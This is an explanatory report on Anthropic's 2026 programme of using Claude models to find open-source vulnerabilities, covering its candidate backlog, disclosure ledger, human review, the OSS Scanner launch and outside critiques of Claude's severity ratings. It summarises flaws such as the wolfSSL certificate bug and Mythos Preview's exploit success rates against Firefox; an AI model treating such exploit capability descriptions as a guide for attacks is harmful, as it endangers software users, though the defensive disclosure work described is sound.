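# Anthropic's backlog of 29,439 possible software vulnerabilities and the launch of OSS Scanner

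## How a suspected software flaw is checked, reported and fixed

By 2 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic had used its Claude models to flag 29,439 possible security flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,123 of them. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends model-written reports, without human review, to projects that sign up. In the launch announcement, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings. Both counts come from Anthropic's general disclosure programme, which predates OSS Scanner and is separate from it.

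Open-source software is software that anyone may read, reuse and change at the level of its code. Much of the internet runs on it, and volunteers maintain most of it. A vulnerability is a mistake in the code that an attacker could exploit, for example to read private data or take control of a machine. Each project has one or more maintainers, who are responsible for the code and decide what to fix. By convention, a person who finds a vulnerability tells the maintainer privately and withholds the details until a fix is released or a deadline passes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

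### From candidate to patch

A candidate is an unchecked finding, either a crash that a Claude model has caused in a program or a suspected weakness that it has described. A person then has to triage it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's May progress report on its programme to give selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work, describes the steps. A researcher first reproduces the problem, which means making the program fail in the same way again, and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, the researcher checks for an existing fix, then writes a detailed report for the maintainer. Anthropic also has to remove duplicates, because Claude can find the same bug more than once.

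The maintainer then has to confirm the flaw, write a patch that removes it without breaking something else, and release a new version. Users are safe only once they install that version. The maintainer may also request a public identifier for the flaw. This can be a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, an entry in a catalogue shared across the security industry, or a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice on the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Anthropic leaves this choice to maintainers, and some release a fix with no advisory.

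A flaw in wolfSSL went through these steps quickly. wolfSSL is a cryptography library that other programs use to secure their connections, and Anthropic estimates that it runs on billions of devices. When a device connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a digitally signed document that vouches for the site's identity. wolfSSL left out some of the checks on those signatures, so an attacker could have forged a certificate and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors.

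Anthropic logged the flaw, reported it to wolfSSL and received an acknowledgement all on 26 March 2026, according to its public record of the finding, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. Claude had rated the flaw critical, the highest of four grades, and wolfSSL agreed. On 30 March wolfSSL reserved the number CVE-2026-5194 for it, according to the copy of the CVE record in Lutra Security's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026). wolfSSL released the patch on 8 April in version 5.9.1 and thanked Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for the report in the release notes, which Openwall (2026) reproduced for its security mailing list. wolfSSL published the CVE record the next day. The official version, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), includes a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and a note from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that it had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as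 of 21 April. Anthropic held back its technical analysis until 2 June, nearly eight weeks after the patch.

wolfSSL released its patch thirteen days after the report, close to the two-week average that Anthropic gave in May for its high- and critical-severity findings. That average almost certainly excludes flaws that were still unpatched at the time. wolfSSL is also a company with paid developers, and it replied within the day. A volunteer with another job may take much longer.

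### Two routes to a maintainer

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, a public page of counts updated irregularly, describes two ways a finding reaches a maintainer (Anthropic, 2026). In the first, one of six outside security firms paid by Anthropic reproduces the issue, decides whether it is a real bug, rates its severity and writes the report. A second wolfSSL flaw, a weakness in a different signature check, was handled this way. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic initially withheld from general release, found it, and an outside firm rated it high. The security company Calif then sent the report to wolfSSL, which also rated the flaw high. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* records that the flaw now has both a CVE and a GHSA.

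The other route is a direct report, which Anthropic sends to the maintainer without having an outside firm check the finding first. Some maintainers ask for this. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that its count of direct reports may include false positives, meaning reports of flaws that do not exist.

Direct reports vary a lot in how much checking they have had. The certificate flaw's record has no rating from an outside firm, but Anthropic's security team triaged the flaw before the report went out. Some maintainers asked to receive findings with no assessment beyond the model's own, which Anthropic described in May as "unvetted". The dashboard gives a single count for direct reports, so a reader cannot tell how many of them a person had examined.

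### What each count on the dashboard includes

The dashboard counts findings at each stage from discovery to fix, and the counts mostly shrink from one stage to the next. The accompanying glossary (Anthropic, 2026) and the dashboard's notes define each count as follows.

| Count | What Anthropic includes in it |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis from Claude, before any triage |
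| Reviewed by external security firms | Candidates that one of the six firms has triaged |
| Confirmed valid | Reviewed findings that the firms judged real, including duplicates and "won't fix" findings |
| True positive rate | Confirmed findings as a share of reviewed findings |
| Reported to maintainers | Findings that went to a maintainer after a firm's review |
| Reported direct to maintainers by Anthropic | Findings that went to a maintainer without that review |
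| Total reported to maintainers | Every finding whose report has gone to a maintainer, by either route |
| Acknowledged by maintainer | Reported findings to which the maintainer has responded |
| Patched upstream | Reported findings for which a patch landed after the report, with or without a reply |
| CVEs and GHSAs assigned | Identifiers of both kinds across all findings in the disclosure ledger, patched or not |

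An acknowledgement means only that the maintainer has responded, and they may still reject the report. "Upstream" means the project's own code, so users may not have installed a patch that was made there. The last row counts identifiers rather than flaws, so the second wolfSSL finding adds two to the total. Each finding has up to three severity ratings: Claude's first rating, an outside firm's if one has reviewed the finding, and the maintainer's if they have given one. The number of critical findings on the dashboard therefore depends on whose rating the reader filters by.

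A firm counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer may leave a real bug alone because it falls outside the project's threat model, which states which attackers and inputs the project defends against. For example, if a program reads its settings only from a file that its own administrator writes, a malformed file may crash the program, but an outside attacker gains nothing from the bug. A maintainer may also leave a bug alone because it is in code that the program does not normally run.

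Anthropic counts these findings anyway because the firms give their verdict first. Maintainers decide whether to plan a fix only after they have received and assessed the report, and some findings have not been sent to them yet. This way of counting is reasonable, but the rate measures only how often Claude's findings describe real bugs, not how many reports are worth a maintainer's time. Anthropic also acknowledges that the firms can wrongly confirm or wrongly reject a finding. It calls the true positives one proxy for impact and the number of patches a more reliable one, though patches take a long time to appear.

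### How the ledger lets outsiders check later claims

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unpatched flaw because attackers could use them. Outsiders therefore have to take its vulnerability counts largely on trust for months at a time. The disclosure ledger is meant to reduce that reliance on trust. It lists the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, each shown at first only as a cryptographic hash.

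A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. The same document always gives the same string, but changing a single letter gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the document, or to write a second document that produces the same string. Anthropic uses a standard hash function called SHA-3-512, whose output is usually written as 128 characters.

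To commit to a finding, Anthropic writes its details into a file with a fixed layout. The file has fields for the project, the flaw's location, the time of discovery, the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm, a description, the steps to reproduce the bug, and a separate hash of the proof of concept, which demonstrates the flaw. Anthropic publishes a dated hash of the whole file but keeps the file private. After notifying the maintainer, it adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date to the ledger. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and normally publishes the file (the preimage). Anyone can then hash the file with the same function and compare the result with the hash on the ledger.

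If the two match, Anthropic has not rewritten the description or raised the sealed severity rating since it computed the hash. If a firm later revises its rating, the new one appears next to the old. Anthropic also promises never to delete a hash. A finding it withdraws stays on the list, marked as withdrawn, which makes it harder to drop embarrassing findings quietly.

A matching hash is not evidence that the bug is real or that its rating is right. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared in public, so an outsider who wants to prove the timing needs an old copy of the ledger. The ledger also omits candidates that Anthropic does not yet plan to report. The wolfSSL certificate flaw cannot yet be checked this way. Readers have the hash and the written analysis, but Anthropic has withheld the preimage, the file that would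 link them, because it refers to other findings that are still secret.

### The 2026 disclosure policy, and why it promises human review

Anthropic applies a 90-day deadline to reports it sends during 2026. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck quotes the policy as it stood in mid-2026, which said Anthropic aimed to share details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. A maintainer who was making progress could get 14 more days. The policy also said Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, which Garrity found to contradict the earlier statement about sharing details once a patch was out.

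The disclosure rules appear to conflict, but the wolfSSL dates suggest how they fit together. The flaw's existence became public with the patch in April, and Anthropic's full analysis followed in June. In May, Anthropic described its practice in much the same way, as disclosure after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one came sooner. The company announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that the deadlines will drop to 30 or 45 days for reports from 1 January 2027.

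Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". The word "generally" allows for the direct reports. Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model and includes a suggested patch if its tools have produced one. It also commits to trying to agree on a sustainable pace with a project's maintainer before sending a large batch of findings. This pacing rule doesn't apply to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

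As a company that sells AI models, Anthropic had a particular reason to promise human checking, because maintainers were already receiving worthless vulnerability reports written by AI. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, described a flood of these reports, which maintainers call slop. People had asked chatbots to find flaws in his code and submitted the answers, many of them about bugs that did not exist. Stenberg later estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He shut down the project's bug bounty, which had paid people for valid reports. A month later he began taking security reports again through the platform HackerOne, but without paying for them.

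A false report takes almost no effort to send, but the maintainer has to read it, try to reproduce the bug and work out why it doesn't appear. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a report could take a maintainer two to eight hours. He also said that many senders could no longer answer follow-up questions about the flaws they reported. If Robinson's estimate held for curl and one report in twenty was legitimate, Stenberg's team would have spent roughly 40 to 160 hours for each real flaw. This figure relies on two people's estimates, and some slop is surely quicker to dismiss, but it explains why Stenberg gave up on the bounty.

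In May 2026, Anthropic cited this flood as a reason for taking care over its reports. It also said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Human review keeps false reports from reaching maintainers, but every true report still needs a fix, so the policy also has a rule about the pace of reporting.

By October Anthropic's description had changed. Its launch announcement linked to Stenberg's 2025 post under the words "mostly slop" and said that maintainers were now getting high-quality bug reports from language models instead. Anthropic has such a model to promote, though Stenberg's figures do date from a period of much weaker models. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) still credits human review with keeping projects from being overwhelmed by false positives. It adds that review delays the reporting of vulnerabilities the company would like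 to share sooner, and offers the new service as an optional fast track.

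## February to May 2026: Claude finds flaws faster than people can check them

### Opus 4.6 and the first 500 flaws

On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that its researchers Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had used it to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. They had put Claude in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with current versions of the projects. They gave it ordinary programming tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of random input to see what makes it crash. They did not tell Claude how to use the tools or build special software to guide its search.

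Claude looked for flaws in GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files, by fuzzing it and then by analysing the code, but found none. It then read the project's change history, noticed a past security fix, and looked for other places in the code that needed the same fix. It found one and wrote a file that crashed the program.

The researchers looked first for memory corruption, in which a program writes to memory it shouldn't, because these bugs are easy to confirm. The program often crashes, and when it keeps running, a tool called AddressSanitizer can still catch the error. A logic error, such as the missing certificate checks in wolfSSL, causes no crash, so someone has to work out what the code should have done.

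Some crashes are of little use to an attacker, so the researchers had Claude critique its findings, remove duplicates and rank the rest. Anthropic's security staff then validated each flaw and wrote patches by hand. As findings increased, they brought in outside researchers to help with both. A member of Anthropic's team or an outside researcher had validated all 500 flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). So Anthropic already needed more reviewers than it had on staff when it published its first large count. VentureBeat later asked the company for its false-positive rate and the number of flaws patched, but published neither figure.

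Anthropic's researchers also fell behind when they tried Opus 4.6 on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say Claude reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time three researchers had validated it and submitted it to Mozilla, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each crash. They sent 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Anthropic later said that all 112 were true positives, which is consistent with the lower count because a crash can be a real bug without being a security problem.

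Nicholas Carlini was more cautious with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. He wrote a short script that pointed Claude at each source file in turn and asked for the most serious vulnerability. By April he had identified five, one of which had been in the code since 2003. He also had several hundred crashes that he had not had time to validate, and he was withholding them from the kernel's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026). One maintainer, Willy Tarreau, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct.

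### Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release generally. The same day it launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source organisations to help maintainers cope with the change.

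In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on about 1,000 open-source projects. They ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the crashes on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused 150 to 175 crashes on the lowest step, about 100 on the second and one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the two lowest steps combined, a handful on the next two and ten on the top step.

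The gap was much wider for exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to attack the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. The researchers had removed some of the browser's other defences, so none of these attacks would have worked on an ordinary user's machine. A working exploit helps a reviewer see that a flaw is serious, but every unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous once attackers have a similar model.

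The search was also easy to scale up, because Anthropic could get more findings by paying for more runs. Claude first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the researchers then ran many copies of the model, each on a different file. Another copy read each bug report and judged whether the problem was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. One was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

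People still had to check Claude's findings. Anthropic sent the most severe ones to professional contractors, who validated every bug report before it went to a maintainer, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues. The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then and agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of them. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. The researchers warned that Anthropic might eventually have to relax its human-review requirements and promised to announce any such change in advance.

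### The first public counts, on 22 May

Anthropic opened its disclosure dashboard on 22 May. Anthropic overwrites the page with each update, but The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reproduced the original chart.

| Stage | Count on 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by external security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed valid | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) |
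| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 |
| Reported directly to maintainers | 1,129 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Acknowledged by maintainer | 1,451 |
| Patched upstream | 97 |
| Security advisories published | 88 |

These figures cover only Mythos Preview's findings, so they exclude the Firefox reports and the 500 flaws from February. Anthropic later added findings from its other models, so the May counts are slightly narrower than those that followed. All 88 advisories were for patched flaws, but the later count of identifiers includes unpatched ones.

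Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and 281 of them had received at least one report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* mistakenly gave 281 as the number of projects scanned.

The security firms had not reviewed the other 21,119 candidates. Of these, 1,129 had gone straight to maintainers, and about 20,000 had reached neither a firm nor a maintainer. Help Net Security counted all 21,119 as unreviewed by anyone outside Anthropic, but some maintainers had presumably looked at the findings they received. VulnCheck estimated that at the pace it had seen by June, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the backlog. The estimate leaves out any new candidates Claude might find in the meantime.

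The firms had confirmed 1,726 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 467 of them, leaving a second queue of up to 1,259. The real number was probably lower because some confirmed findings duplicated bugs that other people had already reported. Anthropic separately said that it had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities still to disclose, so the queue probably held between 827 and 1,259 findings. Anthropic attributed the delay to "capacity limitations" without saying whether it lacked people to prepare reports or maintainers lacked time to receive them. Either way, more reviewers would have made the queue of unreported findings longer.

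### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic published separate figures for the most serious findings. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. They agreed that 1,094 of the real bugs (62.4% of all those checked) were high or critical, and rated the other 493 lower. The remaining 165 candidates were not valid.

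Anthropic then projected that its existing candidates contained nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It got there by applying the reviewers' rate to the whole group:

6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The calculation assumes that reviewers would confirm as serious the same share of the 4,450 unchecked candidates as of the 1,752 they had checked. This is doubtful, because in April Anthropic was sending the most severe findings to reviewers first. If reviewers lower a flaw's rating by one grade, a flaw that Claude rated critical still counts as high, but one it rated high drops out of the total. The confirmed share would therefore be lower if Claude had rated a larger share of the unchecked candidates high rather than critical. If 50% of the unchecked candidates were confirmed, for example, the total would be about 3,300.

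Reviewers had already agreed with Claude's severity ratings less often as they checked more of them. In April, the contractors agreed exactly with 89% of the ratings. In May, only 69% of the real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical were still rated high or critical after review, even though this is a looser test than exact agreement. The April sample was small and may have had a different mix of severities, but the drop is a good reason not to rely on early rates.

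The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out nearly 17,000 candidates that Claude had rated medium or low, and reviewers might have raised some of those. It also includes bugs that others had already reported, so it doesn't estimate how many new flaws Claude had found. Claude had counted 6,202 severe vulnerabilities before anyone checked them. SecurityWeek mistakenly wrote that Anthropic believed the number might reach 6,200 as scanning continued.

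### Maintainers who wanted fewer reports, and maintainers who wanted all of them

In its May update, Anthropic said the bottleneck was "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches", which describes a shortage at every stage after discovery, including among maintainers. On the dashboard, it said more narrowly that human triage and review was "the rate limiting step" on the number of vulnerabilities it had disclosed. By October, Anthropic was emphasising its own capacity to validate findings.

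The May counts fit the broader description better because they show delays in reporting and patching as well as in review. Firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates, Anthropic was holding back hundreds of confirmed flaws, and maintainers had yet to patch about 1,500 of the 1,596 it had reported.

Several maintainers, including those who had asked Anthropic to slow down, told the company they were severely short of capacity. Daniel Stenberg, the curl maintainer who had complained of AI slop, now described a "plain security report tsunami" in remarks collected on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Many of the reports were really good, he said, and he was spending hours a day on them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios in March that a popular project would normally get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but some were now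 getting hundreds at once.

The 1,129 direct reports, 71% of everything Anthropic had sent, went to other maintainers who had asked for unchecked findings. Claude had rated only 175 of these reports high or critical. Anthropic did not name the maintainers, but Mozilla had also chosen to receive unchecked findings during the Firefox work. Its own security engineers know the browser's code and can judge a crash quickly, so an outside firm's check may delay such a team more than it helps.

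The direct reports are hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's researchers wrote in April, that contractors validated every bug report before the company sent it. By late May, Anthropic had sent most reports without that step. It could reasonably say that it had not relaxed its rules, since the maintainers who received these reports had asked for unchecked findings. But anyone who had read only the April description would have expected a person to have reviewed all 1,596 reports.

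A comparison in the May update supports the claim that maintainers were short of time. Anthropic had recently released Claude Security, a tool that companies use to scan their own code and generate fixes. In three weeks, its customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, compared with 97 for the open-source programme. Anthropic said this was largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and go through coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because the customers' vulnerabilities may also have been easier to fix.

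Anthropic responded by partnering with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process bug reports. It also enlarged the programme. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get Mythos Preview, and said it was talking to third parties about greatly expanding the review and patching of open-source flaws.

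### Bruce Schneier's objection to the patch count

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it weird that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no evidence for this in the post. Mozilla's experience suggests that Mythos is better than at least Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in an earlier version.

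Maintainers had patched 97 flaws, or 0.4% of all candidates, but most candidates had not been reported to them. They had patched 6% of the findings that Anthropic had reported, including 75 of the 530 rated high or critical (14%) and 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. However, most of the less serious reports had also been sent unchecked, so it is unclear from these counts whether maintainers patched fewer of them because of their lower severity or their doubtful quality.

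In the update Schneier was discussing, Anthropic had already given three reasons for the low number. One was that it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. This expectation proved partly right. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported findings, or 12%. That was double the earlier share but still low, even allowing for the roughly 3,500 reports Anthropic had sent since May.

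Anthropic also said it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to spot the change. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not estimate how many it had missed. Its remaining reason was that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded security system. Here Anthropic accepts Schneier's point about the patches and gives an ordinary explanation for it, which Stenberg's and Robinson's accounts support.

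None of this answers his complaint about secrecy. The hashes in the ledger will let outsiders check some of the flaws later, but Anthropic could have released more statistics without helping attackers. For example, if it had shown how long each report had been with a maintainer, readers could have tested in June whether the patch count was low only because the reports were recent.

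## June to September 2026: outsiders test the accuracy of the findings

### Why the unreviewed candidates may be worse

By late May, outside firms had judged 90.8% of the candidates they reviewed to be real flaws. The rate may be different for the other 21,000. Anthropic prioritizes critical- and high-severity findings, so the firms mostly reviewed the candidates that Claude considered most serious. On the May figures alone, the share of all candidates that were real could have been anywhere from 7.5% (if all the unreviewed ones were false) to 99% (if all the unreviewed ones were real).

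Echo, a software supply chain security company, raised this problem in an analysis of the May figures. The 90.8% might show how good the best candidates were "and little else", as Help Net Security put it. Bruce Schneier and David Lie had made a similar point in April in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output, because if a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them.

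About nine in ten of the candidates the firms reviewed were ones Claude had rated critical or high, although only 27% of all candidates had those ratings. The firms reviewed only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates that Claude had rated medium or low. Subtracting one set of Anthropic's May figures from another suggests that the firms confirmed about 140 of those 150. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had checked a few of the severe findings itself. The 150 may also not have been typical. Still, there is no sign in these figures that Claude is less accurate about minor flaws.

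The rate rose from 91.4% in late August to 94.2% by 2 November, when the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates. The later rates have the same weakness as the earlier ones, because Anthropic was still putting severe candidates first. The rate should have fallen if the firms had started with the best candidates and worked down a fixed list, but Claude had produced thousands of new candidates in the meantime. Anthropic could settle the question by having a firm review just 200 candidates drawn at random from the backlog. The result would normally be within about seven percentage points of the true rate.

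Echo and VulnCheck, which published the two broadest outside analyses, both sell security products. VulnCheck's business is telling customers which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits if people think AI findings need a lot of sorting. However, most of the figures below come from public records that anyone can check.

### Five "confirmed" flaws in curl

Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, tested Mythos Preview's findings on code he knew well. Anthropic had offered open-source projects access to the model through the Linux Foundation, and he accepted. After weeks of delay, someone who already had access scanned curl for him instead. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how his security team dealt with the results, which arrived on 6 May.

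The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". The model had confirmed them itself, which Stenberg found a little amusing. After several hours of work, his team confirmed only one of the five as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. The other three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already explains.

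The scan did better on ordinary bugs. It described about twenty, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. So the model was good at finding odd behavior in curl's code, but much worse at judging whether the maintainers would consider it a security flaw.

Five findings from one project are a very small sample, and curl is an unusual project. Over the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there, including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. When most of the real flaws are gone, a higher share of even a careful tool's findings will be false alarms. Stenberg said Mythos might do better on other code. From what he had seen, he thought the hype around it was "primarily marketing", but he also said that AI tools in general were significantly better at finding flaws than older code analysers.

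A penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by breaking into them) argued in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the curl result was real but not decisive. Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks had reported the opposite pattern. Palo Alto's latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. But the number of patches is evidence that Mythos finds many flaws, while Stenberg's result raises more concern about how many of its security claims are wrong.

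Anthropic's true positive rate of above 90% includes real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with curl's result of one real vulnerability in five findings. At least two of the five would count under Anthropic's definition, and a firm might have accepted all five, since a shortcoming still exists even if it is documented.

### One of eight critical ratings held

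Echo also tested Claude's severity ratings. For the 27 disclosed flaws with CVE numbers, it compared Mythos Preview's ratings with the maintainers' ratings and with independent scores under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's ten-point scale. Help Net Security gives the results.

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after independent scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
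| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Fourteen of the 27 ratings did not match. Mythos Preview had rated 13 flaws too high and one too low, and only one of its eight critical ratings held up. Echo's chief technology officer, Eylam Milner, concluded that AI had made it faster both to find a vulnerability and "to be wrong about one", as quoted in Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster*.

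A flaw in Temporal Server shows how this can happen. Temporal runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows, and several groups of users can share one installation, each in its own namespace. When a user asked to change many workflows at once, the server checked the namespace's ID but not its name, and then used the name to decide where to act. A user could therefore enter the name of someone else's namespace and have the server use its privileges to delete workflows there. Claude found the flaw by reading the code and rated it critical. Anthropic's record, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), states that nobody had yet reproduced the attack.

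Temporal's developers scored the same flaw 2.3 out of 10, which is low. *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), gives their reasons. The attacker needs permission to write in a namespace on the same installation and must know or guess the IDs of the victim's workflows. The operator must also have set up the server so that its internal components can act across namespaces. The source code shows that the attack is possible under these conditions, but not how many operators meet them or whether people who distrust each other share an installation.

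The developers' score may also be wrong. Temporal was grading its own product, the flaw also affected its paid cloud service, and the database's staff had not scored the flaw themselves. But a company that knows how its customers run the software has information that Claude lacked.

Both Claude and Ghost's maintainers rated a flaw in the Ghost publishing platform critical, according to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026). This flaw depended much less on how people had set up the software. An attacker needed only a key that Ghost puts in the code of every public page, and could then read anything in the site's database. wolfSSL had also agreed with the critical rating of its certificate flaw. Echo counted only one rating that held, so its sample either left out one of these two or used a different score for it. Echo's sample of eight is too small to generalise to the whole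 programme.

### Maintainers disagree with Claude more than the firms do

On 26 August, Anthropic updated its disclosure ledger in bulk for the first time since May. Garrity (2026) examined the new entries for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two grades, while maintainers put 51.3% there. Garrity did not give the number of findings, but the difference is in the same direction as in Echo's result.

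He suspected that Anthropic was using a generic prompt to rate severity instead of one written by an expert. He couldn't test this, because Anthropic doesn't publish the separate judgments that make up a CVSS score, such as how much access an attacker needs. With those, outsiders could see whether Claude exaggerates the damage an attack would do or, as the Temporal case suggests, underestimates how hard the attack is to carry out.

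An outside firm's review seems to close only part of this gap. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings and reported that they matched exactly on 88.0%. The firms confirmed only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. They lowered most of the others to high, and overall they rated 96% of Claude's critical and high findings as one of those two grades.

That 96% probably makes the results look better than they are, since the comparable share in May was only 69%. The November comparison covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report. Because Anthropic reports severe findings first, the comparison may leave out many that the firms downgraded. The firms' and maintainers' figures also cover different sets of findings, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

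A flaw in the storage system MinIO shows the same pattern. Claude rated it critical, an outside firm high, and MinIO medium. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail*, the flaw let an attacker read files from outside the storage area, but only after obtaining the credential that controls the whole cluster. Anyone with that credential can already do a great deal of harm without the flaw.

Anthropic says the firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms consider a project's own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a finding. This explanation is reasonable, and it means Anthropic can fix some of the overrating by giving Claude the rules where they are written down.

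### Flaws that maintainers had already patched

Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He had also noticed some such cases in June, along with an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Such overlap is roughly what one would expect when several groups search the same code with similar tools, and it will become more common as the backlog grows.

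The Temporal flaw is one of these cases. Anthropic logged it on 29 March, and the public CVE record appeared on 1 April. Anthropic's timeline dates the patch to 15 April and the report to Temporal to 8 May. Unless Anthropic had contacted Temporal earlier another way, it reported a flaw that had been public for five weeks. Its reviewers are supposed to check for existing fixes, and a search of the CVE catalogue would have found the public record.

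Human reviewers can catch duplicates, but the longer a finding waits for review, the more time others have to report it first.

Garrity also found that Anthropic's totals did not agree. The dashboard counted 421 findings as patched, while the ledger marked 202 as fixed. The ledger included 82 CVEs and 77 GitHub advisories, but the separate lists of each had 70 and 49. He wondered whether the ledger was "AI-assisted and under-reviewed".

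Some of these differences may be harmless. One GitHub advisory can cover several findings, as happened with the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, so a list of advisories can be shorter than the list of findings it covers. Anthropic also withholds identifiers until a finding's disclosure window closes. But neither fact clearly explains why one count of patches was twice the other, and Anthropic set up the ledger so outsiders could check its claims.

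### Withdrawn findings and the 91.4% rate

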